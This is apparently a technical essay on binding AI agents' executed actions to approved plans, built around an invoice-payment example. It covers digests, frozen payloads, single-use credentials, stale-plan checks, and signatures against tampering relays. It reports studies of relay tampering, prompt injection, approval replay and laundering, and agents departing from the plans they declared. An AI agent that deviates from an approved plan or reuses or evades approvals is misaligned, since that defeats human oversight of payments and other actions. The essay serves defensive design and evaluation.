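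Hashing each step separately suits agents that choose one action at a time. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that records separate digests of the canonical inputs and raw output for every call. These records show which call differs, while a digest of the whole plan shows only that something in it differs. But they do not protect the plan's structure. Suppose the company adds a step before the payment to stop the plan if somebody has already paid the invoice. Deleting that step does not change the other steps' digests.

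Fatmi rejects authorisation of whole plans because the later actions do not exist yet and conditions may change before they run. This is a good argument against giving final permission in advance, but a weaker one against hashing the plan, since a company can use the plan's digest to detect changes to what the planner proposed and still check each call against current policy just before it runs.

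A chain of digests combines some of the advantages of both. Let c₀ be the digest of the tag, user, session, nonce and expiry, and let sᵢ be the canonical form of step i. The software then computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

for each step in turn. In the invoice plan, c₃ depends on all three steps and their order. A change to step 2 alters c₂ and c₃ but not c₁, so the first mismatch shows where the change occurred. An agent can also extend the chain as it goes, without knowing the later steps.

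A chain can end early without any mismatch, because c₂ is also the correct digest of a plan with only the first two steps. If leaving out the last step would be harmful, c₀ should include the number of steps. As with a single digest, there must be at least one value in the chain that an attacker can't change.

Faramesh chains the decision records in its log by including in each one the digest of the record before it, so deleting or reordering old records breaks the chain. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) also chains proofs of execution. The program that produces the proof for one step first verifies the proof for the previous step, so a skipped or failed step makes every later proof impossible. The final proof is 150 to 250 kilobytes regardless of the number of steps. This gives evidence of what ran as well as what the plan contained, but the mechanism is heavy for a three-step payment. For plans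 this short, a single digest of the whole plan is simpler and protects the structure just as well.

### Arguments that the planner does not know yet

The account number is still missing when the company computes d1. The company can hash a template, which fixes everything the planner does know, plus a rule for where each missing value must come from:

```json
{"tool": "pay",
 "args": {
   "account": {"from_step": 2, "field": "account"},
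   "amount": 1200, "currency": "EUR", "urgent": false}}
```

When step 2 returns, the executor takes the account number only from that result. It can then log a second digest, computed over the completed call. If it also keeps a digest of `find_account`'s output, as in *Tool Receipts*, an auditor can later check that the payment used the account number the lookup returned.

The executor has to enforce the rule, because the template's digest stays the same whatever value somebody inserts later. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a runtime that enforces a similar rule for every argument. Each value must come from the user's own words, a field in a successful tool response or a default configured by the application, and only the application's code may convert it to another form. An account number that the model made up would have none of these sources. The rule for the invoice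 is stricter, because it specifies the exact step and field.

The results also need protection from the steps. *Janus* (2026) is a system that checks an agent's steps before their effects go out. Each step declares certain facts about itself, and the software publishes the results of earlier steps under reserved names. Steps cannot declare facts under those names, so a later step cannot pass off its own value as the result of a lookup.

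Sometimes the value already exists but the agent isn't allowed to see it. Ma and Schmid's gateway stores a sensitive document, such as an invoice, and gives the agent a reference ID. The digest covers the ID and the document's version, and the executor swaps in the real content only after verifying the approval. This is stricter than a template because the ID refers to one stored value rather than whatever a lookup may return later.

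*SPA* lets a planner write a step that repeats part of the plan for each item in a list. The digest of a template with such a loop fixes what happens to each item but not how many items there are. A template that pays every invoice in a folder has the same digest for three invoices as for three hundred, so it would be wise to include a limit on the number of payments or their total.

Even without a loop, the rule guarantees only where the account number comes from. If a hostile line in the invoice changes the supplier's name, the payment still follows the template. The user's request named Aster Paper, so the planner could have avoided this problem by writing that name directly into step 2. The company could also run steps 1 and 2 first, since they only read data, and then hash a payment that contains the actual account number. This adds a round before the payment, but the hashed payment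 has no important values left to fill in. For a plan with one payment at the end, this is probably the better choice.

### A zero-knowledge proof tied to a plan

Normally a gate has to see a plan to check it against a policy. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype that uses such a proof to authorise a plan.

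The agent gives the gate four public values: its own identifier, the SHA-256 digest of the plan, a nonce and a timestamp. (SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.) It keeps the plan, its secret key and its private attributes to itself. For the invoice, one such attribute might be the clerk's spending limit. The proof is meant to establish three things:

- The agent knows the secret behind its public identifier.
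- The private plan has the public digest.
- The plan and the private attributes satisfy the policy.

The gate verifies the proof and checks separately that the timestamp is recent and that it has not accepted the nonce before. An agent cannot reuse the proof for another plan, because the other plan has a different digest.

Over 20 runs, preparing the private inputs took an average of 62 ms, generating the proof took 352 ms, and verifying it took 309 ms. These times include starting a new program for each measurement, so a service that stayed running would be faster. One proof for the whole invoice plan takes about 0.7 seconds in total, while a separate proof for each of its three calls would take about 2.2 seconds. Using one proof per plan is faster but makes it more important that the executor then runs that plan.

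The circuit, the set of equations that the proof has to satisfy, has only 531 constraints, while computing SHA-256 inside a circuit of this type usually takes tens of thousands. The prototype therefore probably computes the plan's digest outside the proof and passes it in as a given value. If so, the proof is tied to the digest, but it does not establish that the plan that satisfied the policy has that digest. The gate would need access to the plan to check this, which would remove part of the privacy.

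Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge several other gaps. The prototype does not tie the proof to the context, so a proof would remain valid if the company blocked Aster Paper a minute later. The policy is built into the circuit, but the public values do not identify its version, so if the company lowered its payment limit, the proof would not show which limit the plan had met. The prototype also hashes the plan as one block, whereas their formal model treats the action and the resource separately. Nobody has independently audited the circuit, and the proof system depends on a trusted set-up.

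The largest gap is between authorisation and execution. The agent creates the proof before the plan runs, and the proof does not force the executor to run the plan with that digest. Closing the gap requires a check at execution, for which the executor must see the full plan. The zero-knowledge part is therefore worthwhile mainly when the gate belongs to another organisation that should not learn what is in the plan. A company that runs both the gate and the executor can compare ordinary digests with far less computation.

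## Freezing the plan until it runs

Comparing digests protects a payment only if the executor compares them just before it acts, using the same copy of the plan that it then runs. Suppose the accounts manager approves the invoice plan on Friday and the payment goes out on Monday. In between, there may be copies of the plan in a database, a queue and the agent's context. The executor is allowed to run only the frozen payload, which is the exact plan that the company stored at the moment of approval.

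### From approval to payment

For the invoice plan, the procedure could look like this:

1. When the manager approves the plan, the gate stores it in canonical form, together with the user, tool versions and other fields that the digest covers, and computes the digest.
2. The gate issues a credential that allows one named executor to run the plan with that digest once, before an expiry time.
3. When the payment is due, the executor reads the stored plan, recomputes the digest and compares it with the one in the credential.
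4. If the digests match, the executor runs the copy it has just hashed and ignores any version that the agent or the queue supplies.
5. The executor marks the credential as spent, so nobody can use it for a second payment.

The executor should keep the plan in memory between steps 3 and 4. If it hashed the stored plan and then read it from the database again, somebody could change the plan between the two reads.

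A digest without a stored copy would also reveal that the queued plan had changed, but the company couldn't recover the original from it. A frozen payload preserves the original plan, so the company can still pay on time.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) sets out similar rules for single tool calls. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is one inventor's work and has no official standing, but it is unusually specific about the checks made just before a tool runs. The component that would invoke the tool recomputes the digest of the arguments it is about to use, so a permission to refund 12.00 cannot cover a refund of 1,200.00. The component also checks the tool, destination, expiry time and policy version, and confirms that the permission names it.

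If any check fails, the program must have no way to reach the line that calls the tool, so it can't log a refusal and then make the call anyway. Das also requires the company to block every other way of producing the same effect, or to put the same checks on it. For the invoice, the agent must not hold bank credentials that it could use from a shell command.

The order of the last two steps matters if the executor crashes. Das puts them into one atomic operation, so either both happen or neither does. This is easy when the payment is a new row in the same database as the credential, but a company cannot include an outside bank in its database transaction. If the executor pays first and crashes before it marks the credential, it may pay Aster Paper again after a restart. If it marks the credential first and crashes before paying, Aster Paper may get nothing. Marking first is usually safer,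 because a clerk can ask the bank what happened and then request a new approval. Some payment services ignore a payment that repeats an earlier reference. With those services, the executor can send the plan's nonce as the reference and retry safely.

A single credential can cover all three steps of the invoice plan. Only the last step changes anything, so the executor can repeat the two lookups after an interruption. If a plan included several payments, the executor would have to record each one as it was sent, or a restart would repeat the earlier ones.

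### What the separate checks contribute

Jing (2026) built a system of this kind in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* and measured some of its parts separately. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate decides which to allow, an executor with system privileges carries those out, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner often prepares a file, such as a script, that stays on disk until the executor runs it.

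Jing's first version hashed only the description of the intended action, such as running the script at a certain path. If somebody replaced the script after approval, the description and its digest stayed the same, and the executor ran the new script. In an end-to-end test of seven kinds of change after approval, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the approval cover the file's bytes, and none of the seven ran. The invoice system would have the same flaw if it hashed "pay invoice 4471" but not the steps.

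Jing compared two configurations that differed only in whether the executor rechecked the file's bytes just before running it. The benchmark had 31 cases in which somebody changed the approved material, or forged, reused or mismatched an approval. The system blocked 19 of these cases (61.3 percent) without the recheck and 28 (90.3 percent) with it.

A later version could accept the same approval more than once. It blocked 77.8 percent of replay attempts at first, and all of them after Jing made approvals single-use. The fault was hard to notice because the log showed an ordinary approval each time. Jing found it only by replaying a used approval, and found none of the system's four known defects by reviewing the design. A company that freezes its plans should therefore test whether a plan can be swapped after approval or run twice on one approval.

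The numbers come from one author's own benchmark on a single Windows computer, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The direction of the results is easier to trust because each check removes a specific way of getting an unapproved action through. The byte check does not stop actions that the gate should have refused. In a separate group of disguised dangerous commands, the system let through 30.8 percent both with and without the check.

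Single use also depends on reliable records of which credentials are spent. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared; with eight programs, 31.32 percent did. If a lost record marked a credential as spent, that credential works again. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also has the executor write the record itself, because a separate reporting step could fail without anyone noticing. Looking up very old records in a 50,000-line log took 676 milliseconds before an improvement and 228 afterwards. An expiry time in the credential lets the gate reject an old one without searching the log.

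### A changed plan is a new version

Plans sometimes fail for innocent reasons. If Aster Paper has changed its name, `find_account` may return nothing, and the planner may suggest looking the company up by tax number instead. The revised plan should become version 2, with its own digest, approval and credential. If the old approval covered revisions, an agent could get a harmless plan approved and then turn it into something else.

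The company should cancel the credential for version 1 when it approves version 2. Otherwise both versions could run, and Aster Paper would receive the money twice.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* forbids changes to the structure of an existing plan version. It defines structure as the steps and the dependencies between them, and treats each step's settings as a separate part of the plan. This distinction is dangerous for a payment, because the amount and the account are settings. A frozen payload has to fix both the structure and the settings.

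The same paper lets an agent recover from a failure by first retrying the step, then repairing part of the plan, and only then writing a new plan. Only a retry fits within an existing approval, because the other two change what the executor will do. Even a retry is safe only for steps such as lookups. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, so it does not show how often a real system would have to ask for approval again.

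A planner can avoid some of these requests by writing the likely alternatives into the original plan. For instance, the invoice plan could include a rule that the executor stops and notifies the clerk if it finds no account. The approver approves both outcomes at once, and the executor chooses between them with an ordinary condition in code.

### Why the executor should not improvise

The digest of a frozen plan can be correct while the executor does something else, which is a real risk if the executor is a language model. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measured how often this happens with three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). Each model wrote a plan, which then went to a general ReAct loop running the same model. A rule-based checker counted a run as faithful if the loop carried out, in the planned order, all the steps that the checker could verify.

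The table gives the percentage of faithful runs, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

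The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12 percent on SWE-bench. The models generally kept to short plans more often than to long ones.

These percentages are rough because the steps are in ordinary language, and people can often disagree about whether an action completes one. On a sample of 100 runs, two people agreed with each other only slightly better than the checker agreed with either of them, and all three agreement scores were low (0.31 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The models are also fairly small or inexpensive, and the strongest current ones may follow plans more closely. However, the checker allowed extra actions between the planned steps, which is too lenient for a payment system because the approver did not agree to those actions.

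Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. A household robot that finds the cup in the first cupboard has no reason to open the second. To find out what strict execution costs, one can compare the success rates on ALFWorld of three kinds of executor:

| Model | ReAct loop with the plan as text | Fixed plan, no changes | Remaining steps revised after each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% | 63% |
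| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15% | 52% | 55% |

Following a fixed plan worked at least as well as giving the plan to a general loop, and much better for Gemma, but it did 4 to 11 percentage points worse than revising the plan along the way. The gap is probably smaller for routine payments, since an agent paying a known supplier has less to discover than one searching a house. For tasks that need a lot of exploration, it is better to let the agent explore with read-only tools and freeze the action it finally proposes than to freeze a whole plan.

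Plain code can run the invoice plan without a model. If a step in another plan needs a model, for example to summarise a document, the code can call one and treat its answer as data, so even a wrong answer cannot add a payment.

### When the plan is unchanged but the facts are not

Freezing ensures that the company runs Friday's plan on Monday, even if Aster Paper sent a corrected invoice for 1,100 euros on Saturday. Looking up the latest invoice before paying does not by itself prevent the wrong payment, because the executor may read the new amount and still pay the old one written in the plan.

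*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) reports this behaviour in agents that share a memory. The researchers ran 30 workflows in which a requirement changed and no software checked the plan. Only 3 of the executors had an outdated copy of the requirement. In 15 runs, the executor had the current requirement in its memory but took the wrong action because it followed a plan that another agent had derived from the old requirement.

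Their system, PlanFence, stores links from each plan to the exact versions of the records that the planner used. The application's developers declare which records matter for each protected action. Just before such an action, the software compares three versions of every declared record x:

- F(x) is the version from which the planner derived the plan.
- C(x) is the version in the executor's own memory.
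- H(x) is the current version, according to whoever is responsible for the record.

PlanFence allows the action only if F(x) = C(x) = H(x) for every declared record. Suppose the original invoice is version 1 and the corrected one is version 2. An executor that has just refreshed its memory has C = H = 2, so a check of its memory alone would pass. But the plan was based on the original invoice, so F is still 1 and PlanFence stops the payment. It then requests one replacement plan based on the current records and checks it the same way. If there is another mismatch, or any version information is missing, it blocks the action.

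Chen and colleagues tested this with five agents in 30 workflows, each with one change after planning. An executor that refreshed its memory only after choosing an action followed the outdated plan all 30 times. The agents completed all 30 tasks correctly with PlanFence, and also with a central service that kept the history of every plan.

Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the version numbers. The researchers also tested S-Bus, an existing system that validates shared data. It detected none of 30 conflicts in plans that one agent had passed to another, because it had a record only of what the second agent had read. When they gave it the version numbers of the data behind the original plan, it detected all 30. A company could therefore put the version numbers of the invoice and the supplier's record into the frozen payload and compare them with its database before paying. Zhang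 and colleagues' system similarly ties an approval to the current revision of a task.

PlanFence checks only versions, not whether anyone has authorised the replacement plan. For a payment, the new plan would need a new approval. The check also misses changes to any record that the developers forgot to declare, and a plan based on current records can still be wrong. In a control test where nothing changed, 2 of 30 recorded decisions failed the task.

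Declaring too many records also has a drawback, since changes to them can block the plan. When replanning took two seconds and the declared records changed twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts, but it blocked none when unrelated records changed at the same rate. The check itself is quick, typically delaying each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds in simulations of mobile networks.

A record can still change in the short time between the check and the action. In one live test, this happened and the action went ahead. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was an early attempt to measure it in agents, using GPT-4o, now an old model. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks from AgentDojo. In 56 of them, a later tool call relies on something that an earlier call read and that somebody could change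 in the meantime.

They combined three defences. One reworded the user's request to discourage risky plans, another looked for risky pairs of calls, and a third merged such pairs into a single tool. Together they reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight runs to five. This small improvement is hard to interpret because, in a separate test, the automatic detector found only 14 percent of the vulnerable call sequences that the planner produced. The planner wrote vulnerable plans for 55 tasks, and 14 percent of 55 is about eight, which matches the number of vulnerable runs without the defences. The reported figures may therefore count only the cases that the detector noticed.

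Merging the calls had a clearer effect, cutting the average time between check and use from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. A payment system can close the gap completely if the invoices and outgoing payments are in one database. `pay` can then take the expected version of the invoice as an argument and compare it with the current one in the same transaction that creates the payment. When the record belongs to another organisation, the company can usually only shorten the gap.

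### Saved plans in Terraform

Engineers who manage cloud infrastructure already work with frozen plans. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, reads text files that describe servers, networks and access rights, and changes the infrastructure to match. An engineer can have Terraform calculate these changes first and save them to a file that colleagues can review. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying that file later makes only the changes in it, even on a different machine. The file contains a snapshot of the configuration, the input variables and the versions of the plug-ins that Terraform uses to reach each cloud service. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, nobody can add planning options when applying the file, because it already holds the final decisions.

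Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. It keeps a record, called the state, of the infrastructure it manages. Each snapshot of the state has a serial number that increases with each new snapshot, and an identifier for the series it belongs to. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the saved plan includes both values. Terraform won't apply the plan unless both exactly match those in the latest snapshot. This resembles PlanFence's comparison of F with H, except that Terraform treats the whole state as one record.

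A check this broad refuses some plans unnecessarily. Another forum answer, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, gives an example: importing an existing resource into the state makes a saved plan stale even if nothing in the plan is wrong. The check can also miss real changes. If an engineer edits a server directly through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's state and its serial number stay the same until Terraform next updates the state.

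The serial number also usefully makes many saved plans single-use, because applying a plan normally changes the state. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user tried to view a plan while it was being applied and found that it was already stale. It was still stale after the run failed. This is inconvenient, but after a partial failure it is sensible to calculate a new plan from what exists.

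Terraform has no equivalent of the credential. It applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, because passing the file counts as approval. Anyone with the necessary access can apply a file that no colleague has reviewed, so a company that wants to prevent this has to add its own check. HashiCorp also warns that plan files can contain passwords and other secrets in plain text, even if the engineer marked them as sensitive. A frozen payment plan may contain account numbers and personal data, so the company should restrict who can read it as well as who can change it.

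When planning and applying happen on different machines, HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends saving the entire working directory along with the plan and restoring it at the same path. Otherwise, the second machine may lack files that the first one created during planning.

### Files that an approved file relies on

Many approval systems record only one file or command, even though running it brings in many others. For example, a reviewer might approve a deployment file that tells Terraform to apply everything in a folder. Other files define the access rights that Terraform will grant, and somebody can edit those files without changing the approved one.

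*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines how often a file's dependencies change during normal software development while the file itself does not. The study covers 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. For each repository, Hossen chose a file that a reviewer might approve and worked out which other files its execution depends on. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (54.6 percent) left the chosen file unchanged, so a check of its digest would have accepted all 296.

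The exact share is uncertain because one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Without it, the share is 43.6 percent. Hossen also selected only files that depend on others, so the result provides little evidence about self-contained scripts. But such changes occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories, and none of them involved an attack. In a demonstration on a local copy, Hossen changed one line in a settings file and reduced the number of approvers required for high-risk changes from one to zero, without changing the policy file that a reviewer would have approved.

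The simplest solution is to approve a complete snapshot of the repository and run exactly that. This does not suit a standing approval, such as permission to run a deployment command for the next month, because any edit would end it. For standing approvals, Hossen proposes a digest of the "authority set", which is all the files that the run is configured to read. In these repositories, such an approval would need renewal after about one commit in ten.

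Deciding which files belong in the set is harder. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to produce the digest themselves. They calculated it correctly in 61 of 62 runs. But in 16 runs on the same Terraform deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out every Terraform file. Newer models may choose better, but a correct digest would still not show whether the list was complete. Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the digest and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs. The agent's list can serve as a suggestion.

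The invoice system also has hidden inputs of this kind. If `pay` reads the bank's address from a configuration file, somebody could redirect the payment by editing that file, without changing the plan or the version number of `pay`. The frozen payload should include the file's digest, and the executor should check that digest along with the plan's.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that a token that checks only the fields of a call misses side effects below the call, such as those of a script that the approved command starts. An operating-system sandbox can stop some of these because it limits what a program may change, whichever command started it. In Jing's model of the complete system, adding a sandbox reduced the share of disguised dangerous commands that got through from 30.8 to 7.7 percent. Tests on the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate. The sandbox blocked writes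 outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace.

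## Independent anchors for the plan's hash

A digest that arrives with a plan shows only that the two match, since anyone who replaces the plan can compute a new digest for it. A frozen payload has the same weakness if its digest is in the same database, because an intruder can change both before execution and the executor's check will still pass.

The digest needs an independent anchor, meaning a reference value, key or record that someone able to alter the plan can't also alter. The simplest anchor for the accounts department is its own signing key. When the gate freezes the invoice plan, it signs the digest with a private key that nobody can reach from the database, and the executor verifies the signature before paying. The intruder can still edit the plan but can't sign the new digest.

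The gate's key protects the plan only after the gate has received it. If a relay swapped the account number earlier, the gate would freeze and sign the altered plan. Protecting the plan on its way to the gate requires an anchor from someone who had the plan before the relay did, or who knew in advance what it should contain.

### A signature from the model provider

The model provider has the plan before any relay does, so it can sign the plan at the source. Luo and colleagues define the check that agents currently lack. If c is again the part of a response that the software executes, auth_S(c) = 1 means that model S produced c. On a direct connection, nobody can replace c, so the agent can assume that auth_S(c) = 1. With a relay in between, the agent computes exec(c) without checking auth_S(c), so it would also run any replacement c′ that fits the schema. Luo and colleagues call this the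 response-path integrity gap, and it exists even when the relay is honest.

They measured the possible damage by running their own dishonest relay with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One test used SWE-bench bug fixes for Django, a web framework. Twelve of the 18 issues were suitable, which gave 60 runs. The relay weakened the security of each fix, and a hidden security test failed in 69.0 percent of runs, compared with 10.5 percent without tampering. The public tests, which a developer would see, passed in 51.7 percent of the tampered runs. At least 17 percent of runs therefore produced an insecure fix that also failed its public tests, which a developer might have caught.

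The result on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, is more worrying because it counts only solutions that passed the public tests. The relay's change was present in 99.7 percent of them, compared with 72.6 percent across all APPS tasks, including those the models failed.

On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers agents in ten roles, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1 percent of tasks, while direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6 percent. Luo and colleagues warn that the two rates are not directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, whereas a relay acts after the model has finished. The gap suggests that safety training offers little protection against relays, rather than that relays are a more sophisticated attack. The relay's success rate ranged from 61.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4 percent for MiniMax-M2.5.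 All the main figures come from single runs.

Their remedy, sign-c, consists of a gateway in front of the model and a small program, called a shim, beside the agent. For session s and turn t, with request q, the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here κ is a canonical form. For a response, κ keeps the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. The shim recomputes b from what the agent sent and received, and lets the agent act only if the result matches and the signature is valid.

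If a relay replaces `$2.account` in the invoice plan, H(κ(c)) changes, and the relay can't sign the new value because it doesn't have the provider's private key. The session and turn prevent it from replaying last month's signed plan, and the request digest prevents it from answering with a plan the model wrote for a different request. The shim signs outgoing requests in the same way, so the relay can't add text to the prompt either.

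Luo and colleagues chose to sign only the tool calls because a signature over the whole response fails as soon as an honest relay reformats it, and encrypting the whole exchange hides the model's name, which the relay needs to forward the request. The prose x remains unsigned, so a relay could still change the description of the payment that the clerk reads. An approver should therefore read the signed plan rather than the model's summary of it. Some agents run code that they find in the ordinary text of a response, and for those κ would have to cover that text too.

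A relay could also remove the signature in case the agent accepts unsigned plans. To prevent this, the shim stores the provider's public key for each route, along with a rule that responses must be signed, and treats a missing signature like an invalid one. The relay can still block messages, but the user will notice.

The key and the rule must reach the shim without passing through the relay. The shim can fetch them directly from the provider's website, or the user can install them as part of a signed program. If the relay's operator also supplies that program, they can replace the key, and the signature no longer protects anything.

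In the tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and accepted all 694 genuine ones. It took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167 percent of the model's response time. The genuine responses had been changed only in field order and spacing. Relays may also reassemble streamed responses or convert them between providers' formats, and sign-c might wrongly reject genuine responses changed in these ways.

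The main obstacle is adoption, because a real deployment needs the provider to run the signing gateway, which Luo and colleagues ran themselves. One provider can start without waiting for the others, and the overhead is so low that there is little technical reason not to.

The signature proves that the provider returned these tool calls in response to this request. The company still has to trust the provider, and the signature does not protect against prompt injection.

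### Attested hardware for relays

A company that can't wait for providers can use a relay whose operator has no access to the traffic. Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS, which runs its message-handling code in an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program in the enclave and signs a statement that contains it. The measurement identifies the relay's code, not the plan.

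At the start of each session, a client-side program checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with one it has stored. It also checks that debugging is off and that the statement is fresh and belongs to this connection. It sends the prompt only after these checks pass. The enclave forwards the request and the response byte for byte, and only to addresses built into its program. The operator still manages accounts and billing.

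The stored measurement has the same problem as a digest that comes with a plan. If the client copied it from the operator's website without looking at the code, a dishonest operator could publish the measurement of a malicious program. Xie and colleagues therefore have each client read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the measurement matches. The client also checks that the release is in a public log, so the operator can't secretly give one client a different version.

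Few customers would read a large program, so the trusted part has only 851 lines. Xie and colleagues also tried giving coding agents the job of reading the code. They planted ten faults in a small test version, and Claude Code found all ten while Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but an operator who wanted to hide a flaw would try harder than the researchers did.

Liu and colleagues described four kinds of relay attack, from altered tool calls to stolen credentials. All four worked on an ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 milliseconds from the enclave and the client's checks. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request.

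For streamed responses, AEGIS has an advantage over a provider's signature because it protects each piece as it arrives. An agent that checks a signature over the finished list of tool calls has to wait for the whole list. But AEGIS protects only the connection, so the company has nothing to verify later. When the invoice plan reaches the company's database, it needs another anchor, such as the gate's signature.

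The company must trust the hardware, the audited code, the provider and the authorities that certify websites' identities. AEGIS does not defend against physical attacks on the enclave. It also does not defend against attacks that infer the enclave's secrets from the processor's behaviour, and researchers have broken enclaves this way. The operator can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. This threatens the company's privacy but doesn't let the operator change a payment.

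### Running the model again

A verifier can also check a plan's origin by testing whether the declared model could have written it. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes recording the inputs and settings of each interaction so that a verifier can rerun the model. The verifier flags the interaction if the outputs differ by more than a threshold the agent declared beforehand.

This check requires no special key, but the verifier needs its own access to the model. If it reruns the request through the same relay, the relay can alter both answers in the same way. The recorded inputs must also be stored where the relay can't alter them.

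Rerunning every request would roughly double the cost, so a company might check only a random sample. Suppose a share ε of all outputs did not come from the declared model. If every check detects such an output, the chance of passing n random checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability α gives the bound in Zhou's paper:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and 100 successful checks, the company can rule out a share above about 3 percent. This helps catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much less useful against a relay that alters one plan in a thousand, which would pass 100 checks about 90 percent of the time. To protect the payment to Aster Paper, the company would have to rerun that request before paying.

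Even then the comparison is difficult because models do not always repeat themselves. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons with nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency differed by a factor of 5.8. A loose threshold allows harmless differences in wording, but it may also allow a changed account number, because that changes very little of the text. An exact comparison of canonical tool calls would catch the change, but it would also raise false alarms whenever the model numbers its steps differently.

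General tests of a model's style do not solve this. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test of whether text came from the declared model, and it flagged 54.2 percent of the tampered runs. Such tests don't cover the tool calls, where the damage occurs.

Zhou shows that when several agents work in sequence, one agent whose output nobody can verify breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it. A less consistent model is therefore a bigger problem in the middle of the chain than at the end. A provider could avoid reruns by running the model itself on attested hardware, and the company would then also need to trust the provider less. Neither reruns nor attested hardware would catch prompt injection, because a rerun includes the same hostile email and will probably produce the same plan.

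### Steps that an organisation signs in advance

For a payment, the company may care more about whether it authorised the plan than about which model wrote the plan. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a system in which a staff member signs the permitted steps before the agent starts work. The planner still reads the request and proposes tool calls, but it cannot execute anything the signed steps do not allow.

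Each step is a template that names a tool, fixes some arguments and restricts the others, for example to a list of permitted values. The signer links the templates from last to first. For the invoice, the chain would look like this, where each B is a block of signed instructions:

```text
B4   = (pay 1200 EUR to the account from find_account, zeros)
B3   = (find_account for Aster Paper, H(B4))
B2   = (read_invoice 4471, H(B3))
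B1   = (description of the whole task, H(B2))
head = (H(B1), number of blocks = 4, signature)
```

One signature on the head protects every block, because a change to B4 alters H(B4), which changes B3, and so on up to H(B1). The zeros mark the end, so nobody can append a fifth block. The head also contains the number of blocks, which prevents anyone from cutting the chain short. This chain can't grow while the agent works, unlike one built from the first step, because the signer has to know the last step first.

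NCS first verifies the signature on the head and stores H(B1) as the digest it expects next. It then repeats the following procedure for each block:

1. It hashes the block and compares the result with the expected digest.
2. It releases the template to the planner.
3. The planner proposes a tool call (except for B1, which only describes the task).
4. Ordinary code checks the tool and its arguments against the template and runs the call if they fit.
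5. It stores the next digest in the chain as the new expected value.

The planner doesn't receive the `pay` template until the lookup has run, so it can't skip the lookup. The check on arguments depends on their type. Identifiers must match exactly, while the order of items in a list may not matter. For invoice lines, NCS can ignore the order but still count duplicates, because two identical charges are not the same as one.

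Weng and colleagues tested NCS on AgentDojo with four models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attacks without NCS | Attacks with NCS | Tasks without NCS | Tasks with NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
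| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The remaining 8.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini came from one attack that only had to make the agent mention a certain hotel. NCS controls tool calls, not what the agent writes to the user.

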